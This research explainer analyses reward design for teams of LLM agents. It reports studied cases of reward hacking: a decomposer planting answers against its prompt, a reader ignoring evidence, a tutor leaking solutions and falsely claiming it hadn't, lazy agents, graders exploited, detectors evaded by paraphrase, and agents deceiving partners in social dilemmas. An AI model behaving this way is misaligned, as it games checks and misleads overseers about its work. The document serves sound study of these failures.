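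In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer tested this with 60 simulated agents that each chose which nights of the week to go to a bar. The team scored badly on any night when the bar was nearly empty or too full. Agents that received the whole team's score learned poorly in all six versions of the problem. Agents with a difference reward did well in all six when the default was an average choice of nights. Their performance was less consistent with other defaults, so the choice of default can matter a great deal.

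A task for two agents, A and B, shows where difference rewards are informative and where they fail. In each case below, the team succeeds and scores 1. It would score 0 if neither agent took part.

| Case | Score without A | Score without B | Shared reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does the work and B is idle | 0 | 1 | 1 each | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 |
| Either could do the work alone | 1 | 1 | 1 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |
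| The work needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 each | 1 each | 0.5 each |

In the first case, the difference reward gives the idle agent nothing, while the shared reward gives it the full amount. In the second case, two competent agents both receive nothing, because the team would still have succeeded with only one of them. Either agent can therefore stop working without losing any reward. The other then earns 1 for its work, so the team should keep one worker but may lose the second. That is a problem if the designer wanted two independent answers as a safeguard. Similarly, removing a reviewer changes nothing if the draft is already correct, so a difference reward gives the reviewer credit only when it catches a mistake.

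The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles the second case better. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time and averages how much each adds over every possible order. With two agents there are only two orders. If v is the score that a given set of agents would get, then A's share is

½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)].

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses this two-agent form to divide rewards between LLM agents. The shares always add up to the team's score minus what it would score with no agents. Difference rewards do not guarantee this, and in the third case above they add up to 2 when the team scores only 1. Lenat and Eurisko's tournament win also needed both of them, so the Shapley value would have split the credit equally.

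The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with team size, because a team of n agents has 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,024 for ten agents. Some subsets also have no clear meaning in a workflow with a fixed order, such as one that includes a solver but not the planner that runs before it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related point that structured cooperation needs a notion of value that reflects its structure.

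In practice, LLM researchers approximate each agent's credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner and several workers that use tools. The paper describes SHARP's credit as Shapley-based, but each worker gets the team's accuracy reward minus the reward after that worker's part of the run is masked. This is a difference reward with removal as the default, so two redundant workers would both get zero instead of half each. SHARP adds this credit to a shared accuracy reward and a reward for valid tool calls. It averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, against 30.81 for MATPO, the strongest competing method, which gives all its agents the same reward. This is a modest gain in correct answers, not evidence that agents keep to their roles better.

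COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, avoids both the extra runs and the choice of a default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train a "critic", a network that estimates the team's future reward Q for any combination of actions. COMA then compares the action that an agent took with the average over all the actions it might have taken:

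Advantage = Q(action taken) − Σ [probability of each possible action × Q(that action)].

The other agents' actions stay fixed throughout. The sum on the right is the counterfactual baseline. In StarCraft battles, COMA performed significantly better than other methods in its family. COMA is harder to apply to language models because nobody can list every message a planner might write, whereas a StarCraft unit has a short list of moves that the critic can evaluate all at once. Liu and colleagues chose group averages over a central critic partly because critics scale badly to so many actions.

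Work on LLM teams still rarely assigns credit to single messages. In a pool of 84 works assembled by Zhang (2026) for *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, only one explicitly estimates the counterfactual effect of a single message. Of the 51 works with a labelled reward type, 10 use a shared reward, 15 a hybrid and only three a role-based reward. Zhang selected the works by hand, so these counts may not hold for the whole field.

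### Why credit for contribution does not protect roles

All these methods reward an agent for contributing to the result, whether or not the contribution was part of its job. Difference rewards are attractive because they are factored, meaning that they rank an agent's options in the same order as the team's score does. The same property causes the problem. If the team scores higher when the planner plants answers, every factored reward will also give the planner a higher reward for planting them.

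In the invented example, suppose the default is a planner that passes the question on unsplit, and that the solver then succeeds 20% of the time. A planner that keeps its role gets a difference reward of 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, and a planner that plants gets 0.57 − 0.20 = 0.37. The gap is still 0.32, and it would be the same with any other default, because changing the default shifts both rewards by the same amount.

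COMA has the same limitation. Because the planner acts first here, the critic must estimate how the solver will respond to each kind of message. Suppose the planner plants in 10% of its attempts, and the critic has learned the true average rewards of 0.57 for planting and 0.25 for keeping the role. The baseline is 0.1 × 0.57 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.282. The advantage is therefore about +0.29 for planting and −0.03 for keeping the role, so training makes planting more common. Foerster and colleagues show that the baseline contributes nothing to the training signal on average. It reduces the noise, so the planner may learn to plant sooner.

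Shapley values can make the incentive stronger. Suppose the designer scores a planner working alone by looking for the answer in its message. An honest planner scores 0 alone, and a planter scores 0.60. The solver alone still scores 0.20. The Shapley shares are then as follows:

| Planner's behaviour | Team's score | Planner's share | Solver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the role | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
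| Plants the answer | 0.57 | 0.485 | 0.085 |

When rewards follow the Shapley value, planting raises the planner's reward by 0.46, compared with 0.32 under a shared reward. The increase is larger because the Shapley value correctly reflects that the planner did most of the work.

For the same reason, credit can be a useful warning sign even when it is a poor incentive. In this table, the team's score more than doubles while the solver's share falls by over half. An auditor tracking only the score would see an improvement and miss the drop in the solver's share, which is a reason to read some of the messages. A designer can calculate these shares for monitoring without using them in training.

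SHARP's rule for the planner comes closer to rewarding delegation. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero. A planner that answers the question alone and ignores its workers gets none of this credit, because masking the workers changes nothing. But the planner could put the answer in a subtask, have the worker send it back, and build its final response on the returned text. If the response then fails when the worker's part is masked, both agents earn credit for work that the planner did.

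Counterfactual credit may still help against other kinds of gaming. In the Stanford student project *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park found that a coding team was much less prone to exploit a weak LLM grader when given counterfactual credit than when given a shared reward.

### Extra reward terms

If the team's score favours planting, a designer may want to add a reward for good planning. The safest known kind of extra reward is potential-based shaping, and for this purpose its safety is a drawback. It assigns a potential Φ to each situation, a number for how promising the situation looks. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra

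F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping bugs to extra rewards that do not have this form. They proved that rewards of this form never change which policy is best for a single agent.

An example with γ set to 1 shows why the best policy stays the same. Any situation in which the planner has written a clean split with no answer in it has a potential of 0.4, and every other situation, including the end of the run, has a potential of 0. The planner gains 0.4 when it writes the split and loses 0.4 when the run ends, so over the whole run, keeping the role still earns 0.25 and planting still earns 0.57. The early bonus may help a planner discover how to split questions, but planting still earns more.

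A penalty for planted answers changes the planner's preference because it is not potential-based, and no later reward offsets it. A designer can also create such a term by accident. In an LLM workflow, the planner's turn ends long before the run does. If the code adds the bonus to the planner's reward for its own turn but subtracts the offsetting amount from the solver's reward, the planner has an ordinary bonus of 0.4 and the guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer applies.

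When several agents learn at once, the guarantee concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the single-agent proofs to teams in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Shaping does not alter the Nash equilibria, as they summarise the result in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, but it can change how the agents explore and therefore which equilibrium they reach.

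This matters even when the solver is good enough to remove the original incentive. Suppose the solver can reach 60%, but long training on planted answers could turn it into an agent that only copies. The team's average rewards, again invented, might be:

| | Solver works out the answer | Solver only copies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner splits the question | 0.60 | 0 |
| Planner plants an answer | 0.50 | 0.57 |

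Splitting and solving is an equilibrium, because either agent would lower the score by changing alone. Planting and copying, which earns a reward of 0.57, is also an equilibrium. If the planner switches to splitting questions honestly, a solver that only copies has nothing to copy, and the reward falls to 0. If the solver switches to working while the planner still plants, the reward falls to 0.50. A team that has learned to plant and copy can therefore keep doing so even though another arrangement would score higher.

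Potential-based shaping could steer the team towards the better equilibrium early in training, but it cannot remove the worse one. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested such shaping on teams in simulated robot football, including one scheme that encouraged players to take on specific roles. Devlin and Kudenko report that shaping can shorten learning and, in teams, improve the final joint policy. Neither effect stops an agent from leaving its role when leaving brings it more reward.

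Extra reward terms that are not potential-based can change the incentive, but each gives agents something new to game. Liu and colleagues trained summarising agents partly on a reward for "logical coherence", measured by counting transition words. Each additional transition word adds less to the reward than the last, which limits the benefit of stuffing the text with "therefore" and "however" but doesn't remove it. The trained team scored 78.5% on this measure, compared with 56.5% for untrained agents working in parallel. Liu and colleagues describe their metrics as simple approximations, and this one alone cannot show whether the summaries became more coherent or only used more transition words.

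SHARP's tool reward has a different loophole. It averages the validity of an agent's tool calls, so an agent gains nothing by making many valid calls instead of one. But an agent that makes no calls gets zero, so one that needs no tool can still get the full tool reward by making a single pointless valid call. Rewards for delegation, such as those used to train the orchestrator of Moonshot's Kimi, should be checked for similar loopholes.

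The planner can also learn to evade the penalty for planting answers. If the detector searches for the exact answer, the planner can write "the Tanzanian city whose name begins with Dod" instead. So d and f have to be estimated on the planner after training, because a detector that caught 80% of the planted answers early in training may catch far fewer later.

### Separate rewards and conflicts between agents

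A designer could instead give each agent only the points it earns itself. This discourages idleness, but it can also reward an agent for abandoning a role that benefits the team, as in Checkers, another of the games that Sunehag and colleagues used. The first player gains 10 points for an apple and loses 10 for a lemon, while the second gains or loses only 1. A wall of lemons blocks the way to the apples. The team does best if the second player clears the lemons by eating them and leaves the apples to the first.

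In the experiment, both players received the team's total points. If each had kept only its own, the second player would have lost a point for every lemon it cleared and gained one for every apple it took from its teammate, which would have rewarded it for doing the opposite of its job. A bonus for whichever agent first states the correct answer would create a similar conflict between the planner and the solver, because the planner always writes first.

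LLM agents learn to exploit such conflicts. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open models from several families in three social dilemmas, games in which selfish play benefits each player but leaves everyone worse off. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does. The researchers removed the game's name and labelled the moves A and B to prevent the models from relying on what they had read about it.

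Each agent trained on its own reward, with a version of GRPO. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first earned more than constant defection would have earned, then drifted towards defecting. In a second game, two players divided coins worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Private hands of rock, paper or scissors determined which player valued the coins more, and the players could tell each other their hands. The trained agents reported their hands honestly but asked for all the coins anyway. If two such agents split ten coins equally, they earn 55 points in total, whereas giving all ten to the player who values them more would earn 100.

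The models lost their cooperative habits from earlier training when they were trained on the new rewards. In a single run, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters also trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, whose weights did not change. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model had begun to exploit its partner, sometimes by misstating which hand was stronger.

These games contain a conflict by design, so they do not show that every individual reward makes agents selfish. If the planner and solver each get more reward only when the team does better, neither can gain at the team's expense. A designer can check for a conflict by finding the combination of behaviours that is best for the team and testing whether any agent would get more reward by changing its own behaviour.

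Giving each agent the sum of everyone's rewards removed the conflict in the coin game. Piche and colleagues found that agents trained this way reached the maximum possible reward when they played each other, but agents trained on individual rewards easily exploited them. This is a particular risk for a team that includes another developer's agent, which may have been trained on a different reward. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect its partner's incentives, did better. They cooperated with cooperative partners and almost always defected against greedy ones.

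## Agents that do another agent's job

Cao and colleagues trained a real team much like the invented planner and solver, and its planner, which they call a decomposer, learned to plant answers. The decomposer reads a question and some supporting passages, then writes two to four simpler sub-questions. A solver answers these in order and returns the final answer. The original questions came from MuSiQue-Ans, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer.

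The decomposer was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and the solver was one with 0.5 billion. Developers often pair a capable planner with a smaller worker, so the gap is realistic, but the researchers also chose it to increase the pressure to drift from assigned roles. Their results are better evidence that this drift can happen under strong pressure than of how often it happens.

The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers used REINFORCE, which is simpler than GRPO but also compares several attempts at the same question. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data), repeated the experiment with three random seeds and tested each team on 200 questions.

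### The decomposer that planted answers

The decomposer's prompt instructed it to write "#1" wherever a sub-question needed the answer to the first one, and not to fill in answers from the passages. The prompt included a good example, "What is the population of #1?", and a bad one, "What is the population of Nepal?"

One test question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The left column below shows what a drifted decomposer wrote, and the right shows a split that would have followed the prompt.

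| Drifted decomposer | Split that keeps the role |
|---|---|
| Where is Imperial, Texas located? | In which county is Imperial located? |
| Which counties are located near Pecos County, Texas? | Which other county does #1 share a border with? |
| Which other county does Pecos County, Texas share a border with? | |

The decomposer had found Pecos County in the passages and written it in place of "#1", so the solver's answer to the first sub-question no longer mattered.

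To track this behaviour, the researchers measured the share of sub-questions that contained a "gold-answer entity", meaning a name from the answer key. The share rose from 0.14 to 0.60 during training, while accuracy rose from about 0.24 to 0.55. The share increased two- to fivefold in all three runs. Adding a penalty that held the decomposer to its role removed 86% of the accuracy gain, so most of the gain depended on planting answers in the sub-questions.

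The measure behind the 0.60 figure appears to include answers to intermediate steps as well as final answers. Cao and colleagues give the sub-questions naming Pecos County as an example of planting, but the final answer to the Imperial question is Crockett County, which the solver still had to find. A planted sub-question may therefore do only part of the solver's job.

After epoch 4, the share of planted sub-questions tripled within a single epoch. A developer who read the sub-questions at epoch 3, found little wrong and then watched only the accuracy would have missed the increase.

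Cao and colleagues suggest that the decomposer discovered the shortcut during training and then quickly committed to it. "Discovered" is not quite right, because the untrained model already planted answers in 13% of its sub-questions, though perhaps those early plants rarely helped the solver. The researchers also compared the direction in which training changed the decomposer's weights from one epoch to the next, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity rose from 0.23 to a peak of 0.55 around epochs 4 and 5, then fell. They infer that these consistent weight changes came before the planting and caused it, but the two happened at about the same time, so the order is uncertain.

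Training made the decomposer plant answers in its sub-questions more often than ignoring its instructions alone would explain. The untrained model planted answers in 21% of its sub-questions when given a neutral prompt without the warning about answers. The trained decomposer did so almost three times as often, even though its prompt still included the warning.

The decomposer was also getting the answers from the passages. When the researchers removed the passages, the team's accuracy fell to 0.05, and it would have fallen less if the decomposer had been relying on its own knowledge.

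### The reader that stopped following its passage

In the second experiment, a team had to answer yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA by looking up evidence in Wikipedia. A query generator turned the question into a search, a fixed program found a passage by matching words, and a reader answered from that passage. The query generator and the reader were both Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. The reader's prompt told it to use the passages, to say so if they did not support an answer, and not to rely on outside knowledge that conflicted with them.

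To test whether the reader was answering from what it learned in training, the researchers swapped a passage for one that implied the opposite answer. For example, one question is whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California, so the answer is yes, but the swapped passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada. A reader that follows its evidence should answer no, while one that relies on its training will answer yes. Evidence-following accuracy is the share of questions with a swapped passage on which the reader gives the new answer.

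This accuracy fell steadily during training, even as the team got more of its ordinary questions right. Cao and colleagues report a fall from 0.86 to 0.54 in their text, but their table gives 0.589 at epoch 9, averaged over three runs. The table's figure is better to use because it has a stated epoch and matches the 0.59 in their discussion. They put the score of a reader that ignores its passages at 0.506. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, a reader trained with no penalty scored 0.75, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

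The reader's high starting score of 0.86 came from fine-tuning on example answers for three epochs before reinforcement learning began. The original model scored 0.659 with the role prompt and 0.580 with a neutral prompt that did not mention passages. By the end of reinforcement learning, the reader followed its evidence about as often as the original model did with the neutral prompt.

The reader ignored passages because this was often the safer way to earn the team's reward. The search program sometimes returned a wrong or unhelpful passage, and a reader that followed it would lose the reward. By ignoring passages, the reader took over the job of supplying the facts, which the designer had given to the query generator and the search program.

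Cao and colleagues conclude that the reader had learned to answer from memory. As further evidence, they report that it still answered 18.7% of the questions correctly when given unrelated passages, compared with 3.0% for a reader kept to its role by a penalty.

The second test is less convincing than the first. The original model scored 20.5% on it before any training. Each question has only two possible answers, so a reader that guessed on 37% of them and declined the rest would also score about 18.7%. The reward encourages guessing, because a refusal earns nothing and a guess is right about half the time.

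The swapped passages leave the same doubt. A reader that ignored them and remembered every fact correctly would keep giving the old answers, so it would score close to zero, not 0.506. Some of what looks like memory may therefore be guesswork, though in either case the reader had stopped doing its assigned job. Counting refusals before and after training would help to distinguish memory from guesswork.

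### Why checking the answer did not help

Both teams worked on questions whose answers a program could check. As with the three "Dodoma" runs, a perfect checker would still accept a correct answer that the wrong agent supplied. Checkable answers may even make planting easier, because the easiest answers to check are short, such as a name or a number, and a short answer fits easily into a sub-question.

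Single models can exploit the same gap. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, without testing it, that rewards for matching the final answer lead models to guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) likewise treats a reward for the final answer alone as underspecified, because the designer also wanted sound reasoning. In a team, the skipped work can also be work that the designer had a reason to give to a different agent.

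### The tutor that gave away the solution

Human tutors face a version of the planner's problem, since they could solve the student's exercise faster themselves. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor another model in maths. The tutor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whose weights stayed fixed.

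The researchers selected problems that the student could solve between 1% and 60% of the time, using 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. On average, the student solved 25% of them alone and the tutor solved 66%. In the tutor's prompt, the researchers told it never to reveal the answer.

Each conversation lasted up to 16 turns. In about half, the student began with an attempt at the problem, and in the rest the tutor spoke first. The student then wrote a full solution eight times, with the whole conversation still in view. The share of correct solutions was the first part of the tutor's reward.

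The second part was a penalty. A language model judged each conversation twice for whether the tutor had given away the solution, and twice for whether its messages were concise, natural and helpful. If any of the four judgements was a rejection, the tutor lost an amount λ:

reward = share of correct solutions − λ × (1 if any judgement is a rejection, otherwise 0).

With λ at 0, only the student's success counted. The researchers used GRPO to train a separate tutor at each of six penalty weights, with eight conversations per problem. For the final test, they used a judge from a different model family so that a tutor could not score well just by learning the training judge's scoring patterns.

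| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. The student's solve rate rose to roughly 60%, a little below the tutor's own 66%, as expected if the student was mostly copying. In one conversation, the tutor used its first message to greet the student, propose breaking the problem down together, and then solve all of it.

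Tutors with little or no penalty also found a less obvious method, which was to do nearly all the work themselves and leave the student a trivial last step, such as adding 2 and 3. The decomposer's planted sub-questions are similar, because in both cases the agent asks a question after doing much of the work itself.

The untrained tutor gave away solutions in 29% of conversations, so it violated its prompt fairly often even before any reward encouraged this. Training without a penalty tripled the rate. A more capable untrained model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, gave away the solution in 61% of conversations and raised the student's solve rate by 38.7 points.

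Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.5 cut the leak rate by 64 points and lowered student success by only 5 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the leak rate by a further 20 points but lowered student success by almost 10, about six times as much for each point of leakage removed. The leaks that remained under the small penalty were probably the ones that raised student success most, on problems that the tutor could solve and the student almost never did.

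Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues plot these results as a trade-off curve, on which less leaking generally comes with less student success. However, the tutor with λ = 1.0 did worse on both measures than the tutors with 0.75 and 1.25, which suggests that chance differences between training runs can move the results by several points. The broad pattern is reliable, but this table is not a sound basis for choosing between 0.75 and 1.25.

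With the penalty set to λ = 0.5, the tutor leaked slightly less often than the untrained model and raised the student's solve rate by almost three times as much. Some of this improvement must have come from something other than more frequent leaking, such as better hints, or from leaks that the judge missed.

A conversation with the λ = 0.75 tutor shows that the second possibility is real. In the problem, somebody means to press the square key on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number entered was therefore 81, and the correct answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor said that the answer would have been 81, added that it was not giving the answer away, and then asked the student for it. The student repeated 81, and the tutor praised the student for working this out alone. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this conversation as an example of good guidance, although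 the tutor stated an answer and got it wrong. Anyone relying on a judge's leak rate should also read a sample of the conversations.

The solve rate is also a poor measure of learning. The student model's weights never changed, so nothing it learned could outlast the conversation. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) attribute the leaking to this test, which gave the student the same problem with the tutor's words still in view. Only one model played the student, and no human students took part.

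### The same fault in other pairs of models

This problem also arises when researchers train one model to write text that helps another. *Seeing with You* (2026) trains a model to describe an image for a solver and rewards the describer when the solver succeeds. The paper identifies a key failure in which the describer puts the final answer in the caption instead of the visual evidence. Any caption that a checker flags for this receives zero reward.

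In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite maths questions so that other models could solve them more easily. When they left out a penalty for leaking answers, accuracy on validation questions rose quickly and then declined. They attribute the decline to leaked answers, although accuracy is only indirect evidence of what the rewritten questions contained.

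Penalising the question rewriter for leaking answers also raised accuracy on two maths benchmarks, by between 0.6 and 2.2 points. The decomposer, by contrast, lost most of its gain when it had to keep its role, because it could read the answer in its passages. The question rewriter had only the question and whatever it could work out or remember, so an answer it leaked was more likely to be wrong on a new problem.

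### What the cases have in common

The three best-documented cases differ in how the agent was able to take over the work, and in what the designer lost.

| | Decomposer | Reader | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 7 billion parameters, against the solver's half a billion | Its own knowledge or guesses, against an unreliable search | Solved 66% of the problems alone, against the student's 25% |
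| Information | Passages that contained the answers | Whatever it had learned in training | The same problem as the student |
| Channel | Free-text sub-questions | None needed, because it wrote the final answer | A conversation that the student could see during the test |
| What the score measured | Correct final answers | Correct final answers | The student's correct solutions |
| What was lost | A division of labour that people could inspect | Answers that change when the documents change | The student's own reasoning |

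In each case, the agent that left its role was more likely to answer correctly than the agent or program it replaced. That advantage could come from a stronger model, as with the decomposer, or from a weakness elsewhere in the team, as with the unreliable search. If a designer gives the hardest part of a task to the weakest component, the others will probably take it over.

The reader's loss is better established than the decomposer's, because the test with swapped passages measures it directly. If the documents change, a reader that ignores them will give outdated answers. Cao and colleagues argue that when the decomposer does the solver's job, the team can no longer split work among several solvers in parallel, hand it to cheaper models or check it step by step. The point about parallel work is weak for this team, because a sub-question containing "#1" has to wait for the first answer,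 while one that names Pecos County can be answered right away. Losing a checkable record is more serious. Someone reading the Imperial example would see Pecos County in the second sub-question before the solver had identified it, with no step to show where it came from.

The harm from a tutor supplying solutions is the easiest to understand but the hardest to measure here. A human student who copies solutions will probably learn less, but a fixed model could not have learned whether it copied the solutions or worked them out itself.

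### A correct result from the wrong process

The decomposer's team gave more correct answers after training than before, but it departed from the process that the designer had also specified. In the usual examples of specification gaming, the outcome is wrong. The boat in CoastRunners, for instance, scored well without finishing the race, and anyone who watched could see the failure.

The designers had instructed the decomposer not to plant answers, the reader to use the passages, and the tutor not to reveal the solution. But these rules were only in the prompts, while training adjusted the weights to raise the reward. Training can change how a model responds to its prompt, so the model can learn to break a rule that appears only there if breaking it earns more reward.

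A better test of the outcome would expose some of these failures. The tutor was meant to help the student learn, and the student's success on the same problem, with the solution in view, was a poor measure of learning. The tutor's behaviour is therefore close to ordinary specification gaming, and a new problem without the tutor's notes would be a fairer test. The reader's failure would show up in its answers once the documents changed.

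The decomposer's deviation is the hardest to detect, because testing with new questions and new passages would not reveal it. Someone would have to read the sub-questions, or test the solver without them, to discover that the decomposer was doing the solver's job.

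## Agents that stop contributing and orchestrators that stop delegating

An agent can also leave its role by doing too little. In ReMA, a two-agent maths team, one agent stopped contributing as training went on. When Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, it had to stop the orchestrator from doing all the work itself instead of delegating to its sub-agents.

### Blank replies in ReMA

In ReMA, a meta-thinking agent plans the solution and monitors progress, while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They take turns until the meta-thinking agent marks the problem as finished, and the reasoning agent then gives the final answer. The agents share weights and train on a reward that depends only on the outcome.

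Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a ReMA team had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent did the calculation itself and got 2,520 because it accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply. The meta-thinking agent then marked the problem finished, and the reasoning agent copied 2,520 as the final answer. The correct number is 1,260, and a reasoning agent that had counted the letters might have caught the mistake.

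The reasoning agent broke its role by giving a blank reply, because its instructions were to reason step by step. It is harder to say whether the meta-thinking agent broke its role by doing the calculation. Its instructions were to think at a high level, such as by breaking the solution into steps, but they did not forbid calculation.

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model's attention to one message at a time. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier text, so the block hides that message. They compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions barely change, the hidden message had little influence and scores low. A copied message scores low because the original stays visible when the copy is hidden. But a reasoning agent that checks a correct plan and agrees with it will also score low, although it has done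 its job, so an auditor should read some of the low-scoring messages.

During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's influence grew. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the team, all with 7 billion parameters, on a set of maths problems called MATH500:

| Team | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
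| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, with prompts against laziness | 75.6 |
| Trained with Dr. MAMR, their own method | 78.4 |

The first three scores are too close to show that training hurt the team or that the new prompts helped. MATH500 has 500 problems, so a difference of 0.6 points is three problems, and each score has a standard error of almost 2 points. The new prompts also added two instructions at once, that the reasoning agent never send an empty reply and that the meta-thinking agent leave the final calculation to its partner. Either could be the reason the gap in influence narrowed.

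Training with ReMA raised the team's average across seven maths benchmarks slightly, from 50.2 to 52.0, but a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 55.1. A designer who checked only whether the team had improved would have missed that one agent did better.

### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of ReMA's training objective. ReMA gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, then divides by the number of turns so that long conversations do not dominate the training. Suppose two attempts begin with the same message, and one finishes in two turns while the other takes four. With an advantage of +1 for success and −1 for failure, each turn receives the following push:

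| Result | Each turn of the two-turn attempt | Each turn of the four-turn attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Failure | −0.50 | −0.25 |

If both attempts succeed, training reinforces each turn of the short one twice as strongly. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the short attempt produces the larger update at a given turn unless the long attempt's signal, before the division, is stronger by at least the ratio of their lengths, which is 2 here. They also found that attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than other attempts during the first 20 training steps. They conclude that training favours short conversations and therefore lazy ones.

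When both attempts fail, the same division makes the penalty on each turn of the shorter one twice as large, as the table shows. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Zhang and colleagues say instead that training penalises the shorter attempt less. The theorem does not support this claim, because it concerns the size of an update and not its direction. Earlier work on single models, which they cite, found that dividing by an answer's length favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. The equivalent bias in a team would favour long failed conversations.

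The effects on successes and failures can cancel out, so that training favours neither short nor long attempts. Suppose a GRPO group contains four short attempts and four long ones, and three of each kind succeed. As in the Kilimanjaro example, a success then has an advantage of about +0.58 and a failure about −1.73. Across the four short attempts, the opening turn gets three pushes of +0.29 and one of −0.87, which add up to zero. Across the four long attempts, it gets three pushes of +0.14 and one of −0.43, which also add up to zero apart from rounding.

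In this simple case, training favours short attempts if they succeed more often than long ones and discourages them if they succeed less often, whether or not there is a division by the number of turns. The division changes how fast the team learns but not which length it comes to prefer. It may still matter in real training, which is noisier, but the theorem doesn't establish that it causes laziness.

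A simpler explanation is that the reward depends only on the outcome. The meta-thinking agent writes first and has the same abilities as its partner, so it can often solve the problem in its opening message. The partner then gets the same reward for a blank reply as for a careful one, and a blank reply may even be safer, because new reasoning could introduce an error. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would also explain laziness in a team whose conversations all had the same length.

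### How Dr. MAMR tries to keep both agents working

Dr. MAMR changes ReMA's training by no longer dividing by the number of turns, rewarding messages that influence the next message, and rewarding useful restarts.

To calculate the influence reward, Dr. MAMR hides a message and measures how this changes the probability of the reply that followed. One reply gives a noisy estimate, and generating many more would take a lot of compute. Dr. MAMR therefore groups messages that express nearly the same idea, across all training attempts, and averages their influence. Zhang and colleagues call this "Shapley-inspired" because it averages a contribution over several contexts, but it does not compute Shapley values.

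As printed, the influence formula has the wrong sign for this purpose. It subtracts the reply's log-probability with the message visible from its log-probability with the message hidden, so a message that the reply depends on gets a negative value, and training would discourage it. This may be only a misprint, but anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

The restart reward addresses a side effect of more active agents. Their conversations are longer, so the reasoning agent has more of its own mistakes to build on. By writing a marker, the agent can discard its earlier replies, gather the instructions and begin again. If the final answer is correct, the reward is +1 if hiding the earlier replies makes that answer more likely and −1 if it makes the answer less likely. If the final answer is wrong, the signs are reversed. The influence and restart rewards each have a weight of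 0.1, compared with 1 for the advantage from the final answer.

With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter team averaged 58.4 on the seven benchmarks, 3.4 points more than the single agent. Both agents' influence grew during training. Zhang and colleagues then removed one change at a time:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
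| Still divides by the number of turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restart reward | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Removing any of the three changes lowered every score, so all three probably improve accuracy. Some of the differences are very small, though. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 20.0 to 13.3 is a difference of two problems. The table also reports only accuracy, and a change can raise accuracy without making the lazy agent contribute more. Measuring the reasoning agent's influence in each version would have tested the explanation more directly.

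Part of the improvement over ReMA may come from extra training. The base model rarely restarted on its own, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

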